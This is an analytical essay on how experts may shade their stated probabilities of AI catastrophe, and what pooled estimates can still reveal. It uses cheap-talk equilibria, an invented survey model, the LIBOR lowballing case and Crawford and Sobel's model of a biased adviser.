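# Strategic Misreporting by Experts and What Pooled Estimates of AI Catastrophe Can Tell Us

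## Stated risk estimates, private beliefs and why the two may differ

Researchers, forecasters and company executives regularly estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. Some estimates come from large surveys. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, got a median answer of 10% in its latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Others come from standing panels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 2% if it progresses slowly. Individuals also state their own estimates in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human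 extinction within a decade at over 10% in a post that Axios covered in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

An expert who knows that others will act on their estimate of AI catastrophe has reasons to choose it for its effect, though readers usually take it as a report of what the expert thinks. Experts may state a lower probability than they believe so that officials will listen, or a higher one to alarm the public. If enough of them do either, it becomes unclear what anyone can learn about the danger from a median, an average or a list of their estimates.

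### The basic terms

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they actually assign to it. Shading means stating a probability higher or lower than one's credence because of the effect the statement will have. A researcher with a credence of 20% who writes 5% on a form, because 20% would look hysterical, has shaded down by 15 percentage points. People can shade without planning to, and sometimes notice only afterwards.

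P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it. People use different definitions and time spans.

An aggregate is a single figure, usually a mean or a median, computed from many stated estimates. The receiver is whoever, such as a regulator, a legislator or the public, reads the estimates and then makes a decision.

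Most stated estimates are close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers give up nothing to make and that nobody can check, so the speaker's only reason to be honest is how the audience will react. An answer to an anonymous survey is a good example. Resigning from a laboratory is much less like cheap talk because the speaker loses a salary, so it may persuade people who would not be persuaded by a stated estimate.

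Economists work out what cheap talk can convey by looking for an equilibrium, in which speakers and receivers each do the best they can given what the others do. In a babbling equilibrium, messages do not depend on what the speaker knows, so the receiver ignores them. Suppose every adviser wants strict rules and says 30% regardless of their credence. A regulator who understands this learns nothing from the estimates and ignores them, so no single adviser gains by reporting their true credence.

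### What an estimate is worth to a regulator

Information value is the average improvement in the receiver's decisions from seeing the estimates. Suppose a regulator can impose a safety rule that costs 5 units and completely prevents a catastrophe that would cost 100. The regulator imposes the rule only if the risk multiplied by 100 is at least 5, which means a risk of at least 5%.

Suppose the regulator's initial estimate is 3%. Without further evidence, they do nothing and face an expected loss of 3 units. Now suppose they commission a survey of experts who answer honestly. The survey has a one in four chance of raising the regulator's estimate to 9% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 1%, so the average estimate, weighted by these chances, is still 3%. If the estimate rises, the regulator imposes the rule and loses 5 units instead of an expected 9, which saves 4. If it falls,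 they do nothing, as they would have done without the survey. The survey is therefore worth a quarter of 4, or 1 unit.

By contrast, a survey that could move the regulator's estimate only to 2% or to 4.5% has no value, however carefully the pollsters ran it, because neither result would change what the regulator does.

Shading can make the better survey worthless, or even harmful to a reader who trusts it. Suppose the experts produce the high result whatever they believe. A regulator who knows this stays at 3% and is no better off. A regulator who takes the result at face value moves to 9% and always imposes the rule, at a loss of 5 units. Doing nothing would have meant an expected loss of 3, so the survey's value to that regulator is minus 2.

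How much shading matters also depends on the receiver's threshold. A commenter under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Anyone who agrees has a threshold below 2%, so shading between those figures wouldn't change their decision. It could change the decision of the regulator with the 5% rule, because 5% lies between the two figures. Portfolio notes that the median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5% in 2023. If the regulator acted on that median alone, respondents near the middle would have changed the decision by shading their answers down by a single point.

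### Three reasons to shade

People admit fairly readily to giving estimates lower than the ones they believe. The early-2020s thread *existential risk from ai survey results* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people who work on catastrophic risks debate them, contains a rare first-hand account. After two conversations with people who seemed likely to recoil from high probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon, one participant noticed having unintentionally given much lower figures than usual. Another participant attributed such understatement to social pressure, because a researcher who calls a risk unlikely but worth some concern sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a crank. The same participant added a more calculated reason, that a panic might speed up a race between developers or lead to badly designed rules.

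Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar charge in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said that he heard the same people express fear in private. This is one man's account of unnamed colleagues, and softening a phrase is not quite the same as lowering a risk estimate. Still, such softening is what one would expect if speakers want policymakers to keep listening.

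Experts who want to raise alarm, or to attract attention and money, have a reason to overstate the risk instead. Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post as deliberate "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. The reasoning is presumably that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be very powerful. Researchers outside companies have a similar interest. A participant in *existential risk from ai survey results* conceded that higher estimates made their AI-related work seem more important. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited people to be suspicious of her remarks because the laboratory pays her.

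The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Coxon said Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were downplaying the power of what they were building, while others accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to impress investors. Still others thought Hubinger's post was a communications blunder because he had frankly stated a view he should have kept to himself. His "over 10%" is compatible with all of these readings, because a stated number does not show whether the speaker privately believes the risk is higher, lower or the same.

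The wish not to stand out also pushes stated numbers towards the middle. The participant who had caught themselves giving low figures also recalled feeling uneasy, in an anonymised 2020 survey, about giving 65% on questions where they expected many reputable peers to say 10%. They gave the 65% anyway, but someone more cautious about their standing might have written 30%. Economists call it a reputational concern when a speaker cares what a statement will make others believe about their skill or motives, and herding when people move a stated estimate towards what others have said or are expected to say.

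Herding can push estimates up or down. Among colleagues who say 10%, someone who believes 60% reports a lower number and someone who believes 0.1% reports a higher one, so the answers bunch together even if their average barely moves. In the survey that prompted the thread, the median answer to one question was 70% among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, and 26% among staff of OpenAI. A newcomer who wanted to blend in would therefore have given very different numbers at MIRI and OpenAI.

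### Differences that only look like shading

The thread began with a puzzle that shows how hard it is to identify shading from results alone. The thread's survey had 44 respondents, who gave a median of 30% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them intended. A second survey, sent to several of the same organisations, had 75 respondents and a median of 10%. Its median should have been higher, because it asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including deliberate misuse.

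Shading may partly explain the difference between the two surveys, though participants in the thread did not settle the question. The organiser of the first survey worked at MIRI and held a high estimate himself, and participants wondered whether some respondents had leaned towards what he would like to hear. Another possible explanation is the mix of respondents, since MIRI staff made up about 19% of those who named an employer in the first survey and about 2% in the second. The second survey also offered a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. Three earlier anonymised surveys had all produced lower figures than the first one, which does not fit a simple account in which people hide high estimates until they can answer anonymously. One participant objected that two of those three were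 poor comparisons, because one was very old and the other had polled a different kind of expert.

Unclear questions produce this sort of gap even when respondents aren't answering strategically. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A 13-point shift from wording alone is large enough to be mistaken for a change in what respondents believe or a reluctance to say it.

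People also define the catastrophe differently. AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The Forecasting Research Institute used the death of more than a tenth of the population, and Hubinger spoke of extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could describe many outcomes. One person could honestly give a different number for each of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that definitions vary but lists eleven named people's figures together, so a reader who sees only the list may mistake differences in definition for disagreements about risk.

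Self-selection can affect who answers a poll or who enters a field. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has more reason than most to take a job preventing it, so a poll of safety researchers can produce a high estimate even when all of them are candid. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median estimate of around 50% among people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard, against 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also lists changes in the wording, answer format and date. Large surveys can have this problem too. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and according to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies.

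Sincere deference is the hardest of these to tell from shading, because it can produce the same stated estimate as herding. A researcher who privately leans towards 40% but learns that well-informed colleagues say 10% may conclude that those colleagues probably know something and honestly state a revised credence of 15%. A herding researcher would also state 15% but still believe 40%. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread proposed asking people for two figures, their own view before they take account of anyone else's and their view all things considered, which would at least reveal deference. Another pointed out that people with less expertise may defer to an expert consensus that public-facing caution has already lowered. In that case, shading by a few experts affects the sincere credences of many others, and promising respondents anonymity will not correct for it.

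### Why extinction estimates are especially exposed

A weather forecaster could also misreport, overstating the chance of rain to avoid blame when people get wet. But the outcome is known the next day, and after a few months anyone can compare the forecasts with the record. An employer could pay the forecaster by a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast based on the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected pay by reporting the probability they believe.

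None of this works for forecasts of extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives to 2100, the result will come too late to affect the careers of most people now giving estimates, and it would hardly refute someone who had said 10%. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She was criticising the claims themselves, but the lack of a test also removes the usual penalty for misreporting.

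*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasting on the grounds that stated probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress accurately. That seems right for nearer-term questions, such as whether a major government will block the release of an AI system by 2030. A good record on such questions would be some evidence of a forecaster's judgement, but much weaker evidence that they had been candid about the risk of AI catastrophe, since nobody will ever score that forecast.

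An accepted method of calculation could keep people honest even without an outcome to check against. An engineer who tells a regulator that a bridge has a 10% chance of collapse has to produce a load calculation, which a colleague can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no comparable method exists for extinction from AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, whereas human extinction by AI has no set of similar past events. There is also no trusted theory from which to deduce the answer, as physics partly allows for asteroid impacts. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, seems to agree about the lack of a method, if not about the numbers. According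 to IBTimes Australia, he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and in the same interview called 10% within a decade not unreasonable.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a further group said that too little is known to estimate it. Someone who believes the risk is 30% but says 10%, or the reverse, can therefore find reputable experts who give similar figures, and no colleague can show that the stated figure is wrong.

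Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead. Their objection would hold even if every forecaster were candid, because others can learn little from a credence based on little evidence. Information is also lost when forecasters shade their credences before stating them, and weak evidence probably makes this easier. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A researcher that uncertain might be equally comfortable with any figure from 5% to 20%, and could tell a legislator 5% and a charitable funder 20% without feeling that either was false.

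## How different kinds of shading change an average: a worked survey and the LIBOR panel

An honest survey becomes more precise as more people answer it. A large enough survey also corrects for misreporting if respondents shade their answers in different directions, but not if they shade them the same way by an unknown amount.

### A model of shaded answers

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out much about how people really answer surveys. It uses log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −2.2 for 10%, 0 for 50% and +2.2 for 90%. They suit small risks because going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% barely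 changes them. Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds divides the odds by a fixed factor, so subtracting 1.1 divides them by about three.

Each respondent's answer is the sum of four parts:

*stated log-odds = honest centre + personal error − common shading − personal shading*

The honest centre is the value around which answers would cluster if everyone stated their credence. Personal error is the distance between one expert's credence and that centre. Common shading is the shading that all respondents share, perhaps because the whole field thinks high numbers sound hysterical. Personal shading is what an individual adds or removes beyond that, and it averages zero across the field because any shared lean already counts as common. Exaggeration counts as negative shading.

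The honest centre may differ from the true risk. If a whole field has misunderstood AI, even a perfectly candid survey of it will reflect that misunderstanding. The model covers only how well a receiver can recover what the experts think.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the honest centre is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and everyone divides their odds by three before answering. The answers then centre on odds of 1 to 12, or 7.7%. A receiver who knows about the habit can multiply the odds by three and get back to 20%, so the shading loses no information. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) make the same point about economic forecasters in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. In their model, an observer who fully understands the forecasters' incentives can work backwards from a stated forecast to the honest one, but real receivers seldom understand incentives that well.

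Personal shading does some harm, but a pollster can make up for it with more respondents. If the personal errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the honest centre is 10%, about two thirds of the experts have credences between 2.4% and 33%, which seems a plausible amount of disagreement for AI risk. Suppose the experts also add personal shading with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to their errors. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the variance of a single answer rises from 2.25 to 3.25. The pollster then needs about 144 respondents to get an average as precise as 100 honest ones would give.

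Common shading of unknown size is a different matter. The receiver can correct for their best guess of it, but the guess will be wrong by some amount, and that amount is the same in every answer. Suppose the receiver's uncertainty about the common part has a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning that they could easily be wrong about the odds by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. Leaving personal shading aside, the variance of their estimate with *n* respondents is

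0.25 + 2.25/*n*

Adding respondents shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The average of nine honest experts would have a variance of 2.25/9, which is also 0.25. So under these assumptions, a survey of any size is at most about as accurate as a survey of nine honest respondents.

| Respondents who share an unknown lean | Honest respondents worth the same |
|---|---|
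| 10 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 9 |

The first hundred respondents give the receiver most of the information that nine honest experts would, and the next nine hundred together add less than one honest expert would.

A conventional margin of error would not reveal the problem. With 1,000 respondents and an estimate of 10%, the usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 11%, because it accounts only for chance in who answered. Once the receiver allows for their uncertainty about common shading, the range runs from about 4% to 23%. The regulator from the earlier example, who imposes a safety rule if the risk is at least 5%, should then be somewhat less confident that the risk is that high than they would be after reading the first range.

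The figure of nine depends only on the two standard deviations. If the receiver is twice as unsure about the common part, the limit drops to about two honest respondents, and if they are half as unsure, it rises to 36. A pollster may therefore do better to spend money investigating how much people shade than recruiting more of them. Marinovic and colleagues discuss doing this by comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with surveys that print their names.

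Finally, suppose everyone writes 5% because that is what a sensible person says. Economists call it pooling when people with different credences give the same answer. Each respondent's shading exactly offsets the gap between their credence and 5%, so the survey would have given the same result if the honest centre had been 1% or 50%. It provides no more information about that centre than a survey with no honest respondents. The lack of disagreement would also look like an unusually strong consensus.

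### A ceiling on what people will say

Complete pooling is an extreme case. A group is perhaps more likely to have a ceiling, where people with low credences report them freely and people with high credences report the highest figure that still sounds reasonable. Shading then depends on what the respondent believes, contrary to the assumption in the model above.

Suppose five experts have credences of 2%, 5%, 8%, 30% and 60%. Their mean is 21% and their median is 8%. If nobody is willing to say more than 10%, the answers become 2%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 10%. The mean drops to 7%, a third of what honest answers would give, while the median stays at 8% because it depends only on the middle expert, who had no need to shade.

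| How the five experts answer | Answers (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 2, 5, 8, 30, 60 | 21 | 8 |
| Nobody goes above 10% | 2, 5, 8, 10, 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Nobody goes below 10% | 10, 10, 10, 30, 60 | 24 | 10 |
| Everyone divides their odds by three | 0.7, 1.7, 2.8, 12.5, 33.3 | 10.2 | 2.8 |

This is a good reason to prefer medians, but only when the middle respondent can answer honestly. A group that regards low figures as complacent might have a floor of 10% instead of a ceiling. The middle expert then has to report at least 10% instead of 8%, which raises the median. If everyone divides their odds by three, the median falls from 8% to 2.8%, a larger proportional drop than the mean's.

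The ceiling also distorts the median when most of the group is above it. Suppose five experts have credences of 5%, 12%, 20%, 40% and 70%. Under the same ceiling they answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which lowers the median from 20% to 10%. A much less worried group, with credences of 5%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14%, would give the same answers, so no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish the two groups.

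A receiver who knows about the ceiling can still learn from such a survey that at least four of the five put the risk at 10% or higher. That may be enough for the regulator with the 5% threshold. A receiver whose threshold is 15% learns much less, because the two groups fall on opposite sides of it. It may also be hard to tell that there is a ceiling. Many answers at exactly 10% would suggest one, but people also like round numbers, and some of those who write 10% will mean it.

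### When readers correct for shading that isn't there

Readers who suspect shading can adjust the stated numbers. One who thinks AI researchers play down the risk might triple the stated odds. If a researcher honestly says 10%, this reader changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:9 and wrongly concludes that the researcher believes 25%. Another reader, who thinks researchers exaggerate to attract funding, divides the odds by three and wrongly concludes that the researcher believes about 3.6%.

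These misreadings can lead to larger losses. Suppose that the researcher's 10% is correct and that the regulator with the 5% threshold suspects exaggeration. The regulator reads the 10% as 3.6% and doesn't impose the rule, so society faces an expected loss of 10 units when the rule would have cost 5. If the regulator instead suspects understatement and triples the odds, an honest and correct 3% becomes 8.5%, and the regulator imposes the rule at a cost of 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 3.

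The correction also gives honest people a reason to misreport. A researcher who believes 10% and knows that the regulator will triple the odds can convey 10% only by saying 3.6%. If researchers do this, the regulator's suspicion becomes accurate, even if nobody was shading when it began. A researcher can adjust for one audience whose habits they know, but a public statement reaches both kinds of reader at once, and no number will convey 10% to both.

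Correcting for shading works better for a group's average than for one person's estimate. Suppose half of a large group answers honestly, the other half divides its odds by three, and the receiver knows these proportions but not who is who. The receiver can recover the average log-odds of what the group believes by multiplying everyone's odds by about 1.7. But the same correction turns an honest individual's 10% into 16%, and gives 6% for a shader who believes 10%. It is therefore unreliable for a single famous researcher's estimate.

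### LIBOR, a survey of banks about themselves

All of this happened in a real survey in finance, and regulators and economists later examined the answers. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates meant to show what it cost large banks to borrow from each other. Banks and other lenders used it in loans, mortgages and derivatives. A borrower might agree, for example, to pay LIBOR plus a fixed margin. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of contracts that referred to it at $300 trillion or more.

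The LIBOR rates came from a daily poll that asked each bank on a panel at what rate it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. A bank could answer without having borrowed anything that day. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, described the answers as judgements, not averages of actual loans, in the *Final Notice* (2012) that fined Barclays £59.5 million. Sixteen banks answered for US dollars. The firm calculating the rate dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight, a method called a trimmed mean. Each bank's answer was published the same day.

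Trimming handles a stray answer well. If sixteen banks have true borrowing costs of 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%, honest answers give a trimmed mean of 5.085%. If the bank with the highest cost says 4% instead, a plain average falls by about 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but the trimmed mean falls by only 1. If all sixteen banks instead take 20 basis points off their answers, the trimmed mean falls by the full 20, because trimming still removes only the banks at each end, and the eight left in the middle are all 20 basis points too low.

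### Why banks gave low answers

HM Treasury identified two motives for misreporting. Some traders at the banks held positions that gained or lost money when LIBOR moved, and asked the colleagues who submitted the answers to shift them in their favor. A trader might want a high rate one day and a low one the next, so some of these requests would have offset each other, except where banks colluded. The other motive pushed every bank's answer down. Because the answers were public, a bank that admitted to paying more to borrow than its rivals looked as if lenders did not trust it, which was dangerous after the financial crisis began in the summer of 2007.

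In September 2007, Barclays' LIBOR submissions were among the highest on the panel, and Bloomberg asked in an article what was happening at the bank to make others charge it so much. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and the Financial Services Authority found that less senior managers then told the submitters to lower their submissions. One manager instructed that Barclays should not "stick its head above the parapet".

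The regulator's account of 29 November 2007 shows how such a number was chosen. Barclays could see one-month dollars offered in the market at 5.60%, and its submitter planned to answer 5.50%. Colleagues overruled him on a conference call because 5.50% would have been 20 basis points above the next highest bank and would have attracted the press. Barclays answered 5.30%, the same as another bank. In March 2008, after the near-collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns, managers told submitters to match the rest of the market. On the Friday, Barclays' twelve-month dollar answer was the highest on the panel. The following Monday it was 46 basis points lower, and seven banks were above it.

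The CFTC, which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, fined Barclays $200 million after finding that it had routinely given artificially low answers from late August 2007 to early 2009 to protect its reputation. The CFTC traced the practice to instructions from senior management, whereas the British notice describes the origin of the instructions as unclear. The Financial Services Authority's *FSA publishes its Internal Audit Report*, which uses the word "lowballing" for low answers given to avoid bad press, also mentions action against UBS and Royal Bank of Scotland over their LIBOR submissions. *LIBOR* (Hou and Skeie, 2014) says banks manipulated the rate both to look financially sound and to profit from trades.

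Submitters had a lot of room for judgement because the market they were describing had almost vanished. The Financial Services Authority says that lending in London for longer than overnight almost stopped in late 2007 and through 2008. One Barclays manager asked the regulator what the right LIBOR was when hardly anyone was trading. An AI researcher asked about extinction is in a similar position, because there is no record of comparable events to check the answer against, although a bank could look at the few offers it received.

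Barclays, the best-documented shader on the panel, may have had little direct effect on the published rate much of the time. Between September 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar answers were among the four highest, or tied with a bank that was, on 89% of occasions, and the calculation discarded the top four. Lowering an answer from far above the others to slightly above them didn't stop it from being discarded. Barclays' submitters believed that most of the other banks were going even lower, and one wrote in November 2007 that the true cost of money was 5 to 15 basis points higher. If he was right, trimming made matters worse in one respect, because it removed some of the less dishonest answers, which looked like outliers when most of the panel was shading down.

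### Measuring a lean that everyone shares

Some economists who studied LIBOR while this was going on were reassured. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge (2008), in *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil*, concluded that if any banks had tried to manipulate the rate, trimming appeared to have kept the effect small. They conceded that trimming would not have worked if a majority of banks had shaded their submissions, but saw little evidence that a majority had.

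One of their checks was a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the answers already given and recalculates the average each time. The results came out close to LIBOR, as one would expect whether or not the banks were honest. A bootstrap measures how much an average depends on which banks happened to be in the sample. If every answer is 20 basis points too low, the average of every new sample will be 20 basis points too low as well. The margin of error in the invented survey has the same limitation.

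Gyntelberg and Wooldridge did have less comforting evidence from outside the panel. The US Federal Reserve published a similar dollar rate based on brokers' prices. It was on average 1 basis point below LIBOR in the first part of 2007, then about 7 above it from August 2007 to January 2008. They acknowledged that banks lowering their answers to look sound would produce such a gap. But many of the same banks also answered the poll for euros, where no similar gap opened, and the two dollar rates were set at different times of day in an unusually volatile market. Their conclusion was not unreasonable given this evidence, though it now looks too generous.

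King and Lewis (2020), in *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, had more data and a better outside measure to check it against. They compared each bank's answers from August 2007 to June 2013 with the price of its credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the bank defaults and so cost more when traders think default is more likely. A riskier bank should have to pay more to borrow. Yet on a typical day, the banks that swap traders considered riskiest reported borrowing costs hardly higher than the others did, and the answers varied far less than the swap prices.

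In the model that King and Lewis fitted to these data, a bank may gain from a false answer but is penalised for departing from the truth and for departing from the other banks' answers. The resulting misreporting has two parts, much like those in the invented survey. The first pulls each bank's answer towards the rest of the panel, so risky banks report rates that are too low and safe banks report rates that are too high, and these errors average out to zero. The second biases the published rate because it does not average out.

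King and Lewis estimate that this bias lowered the rate by about 5 basis points on average over the whole period and by 25 to 30 at its worst, in early 2009, though their introduction puts the peak at up to 35. On a one-year loan of $1 million, a rate 30 basis points lower means the lender receives $3,000 less in interest. They note that two earlier studies found effects of similar size. The estimate assumes, among other things, that a general shortage of cash raised borrowing costs equally for all banks, and under a different model, some of the gap might be due to something other than lying. But without the swap prices, they would have had very little to estimate from. No similar prices exist for the risk of human extinction, so a researcher who suspects a shared bias in AI surveys has a much harder job.

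Their results also suggest that the answers bunched because banks behaved as though standing out was far more costly than lying. The estimated cost of lying averaged only 4% of the cost of being different. King and Lewis quote an exchange in which a UBS submitter complained that the press wrote about banks for being too low as well as too high, and a trader replied "middle of the pack there is no issue". By mid-2011 the bias was small and statistically hard to distinguish from zero, even though swap prices were about as high and as widely spread as in 2008 and 2009. King and Lewis think banks may have made more effort to answer correctly because regulators were paying attention.

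### Repairing LIBOR, then leaving it

After the Barclays fine, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, whether to repair LIBOR or abandon it. His review, published by HM Treasury, decided against changing how the rate was calculated. Several people had proposed using the median of the banks' answers, but Wheatley found that this would hardly have changed the published rate. He thought it might even encourage cheating, since one bank in a small panel can shift a median more easily than an average of eight answers. He also rejected picking one of the middle answers at random. That would have left a cheat unsure whether their answer counted, but the rate would have varied more from day to day. Neither method would have corrected a bias shared by the whole panel.

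The review mainly recommended changes to how banks arrived at their answers. Banks would support their submissions with records of real transactions, and submitting to LIBOR would become a regulated activity. The review also proposed delaying publication of each bank's answer by three months, so that a high answer would no longer make the news that morning. Same-day publication ended in mid-2013. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge had pointed out that publication also encouraged accuracy, because a bank that claims in public to borrow at one rate and then deals at another risks its reputation with its customers. Secrecy therefore reduces both the temptation to look healthy and the pressure to be accurate.

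In 2012 the review judged that replacing LIBOR would be too disruptive because so many contracts depended on it. Regulators later decided to replace it. *How Correlated is LIBOR with Bank Funding Costs?* (Bowman, Scotti and Vojtech, 2020) describes an internationally coordinated move to "risk-free rates", which are meant to leave out the risk that a bank will fail. Such rates do not require a bank to tell the public how risky other banks think it is. The paper also reports that American banks had come to rely much less on the kind of borrowing that LIBOR was supposed to measure.

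## A single adviser with a known bias: Crawford and Sobel's model and warnings about shared dangers

In the invented survey, the respondents shaded their answers out of fixed habit, so a receiver who knew by how much could correct for it and lose no information. But an adviser who expects the correction can exaggerate further to cancel it, and then even a bias the receiver knows exactly will destroy information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information the adviser can still convey.

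In the standard example, an adviser knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator listens to the adviser and then decides how strict a rule to impose, on the same scale. The regulator wants the strictness to match the danger, and the adviser wants it higher by an amount *b*, the bias. If the danger is *t* and the strictness is *a*, their losses are

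regulator's loss = (*a* − *t*)²

adviser's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The regulator and the adviser both know *b*, and the adviser's statements are cheap talk. The scale can cover a narrower range than 0% to 100% risk. If the regulator is sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 20%, 1 on the scale stands for a 20% risk, and a bias of 0.05 means the adviser wants the regulator to act as though the risk were one percentage point higher than it is.

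### Why exact figures fail and vague ones can work

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the regulator believes every figure. When the danger is 0.40, the adviser says 0.45 and gets the rule they want. A regulator who expects this subtracts 0.05, so the adviser says 0.50. However much the regulator subtracts, the adviser can exaggerate by 0.05 more than that without penalty, so there is no equilibrium in which the regulator can work out the exact danger from what the adviser says.

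Vague statements do better because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" for a danger below 0.4 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.2 for "low" and 0.7 for "high". If the danger is 0.3, the adviser wants a strictness of 0.35. Saying "high" would produce 0.7, which is much too strict even for the adviser, so they truthfully say "low".

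Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the danger lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a corrected proof.

### How wide the intervals are

Let one interval run from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. The regulator picks the midpoint of whichever interval the adviser names. If the danger is exactly *y*, the adviser must be indifferent between naming the lower and the upper interval, since otherwise an adviser just to one side of *y* would want to switch. Their preferred strictness, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

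*y* + *b* = ½ [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For two intervals, this means a bias below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the only equilibrium is babbling. If 1 on this scale stands for a 20% risk, an adviser who wants the regulator to act as though the risk were five percentage points higher can convey nothing.

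With a bias of 0.05, the left side of the condition is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three intervals are possible. Their widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. The danger falls in an interval of width *w* with probability *w*, and the average squared error there is *w*²/12, so each interval contributes *w*³/12 to the expected squared error. The total is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the regulator had no advice.

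| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. For any bias there is also a babbling equilibrium, and a bias of 0.05 also allows an equilibrium with two intervals. Economists often assume that people will settle on the most informative equilibrium because both sides do best there on average, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

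The adviser is worse off too. If the adviser could commit to telling the truth, the regulator would always choose a strictness 0.05 below what the adviser wants, and the adviser's loss would be 0.0025. In the three-interval equilibrium, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.018. The adviser would therefore promise honesty in advance if they could, but would want to break that promise once they knew the danger.

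### Advisers who want a lower figure

If the adviser instead wants the rule to be more lenient by 0.05, the boundaries flip to 0.533 and 0.867, and the highest interval is the narrowest. On the 20% scale, this adviser's top statement means a risk between about 17% and 20%, while the top statement of an adviser who wants stricter rules means a risk between about 9% and 20%.

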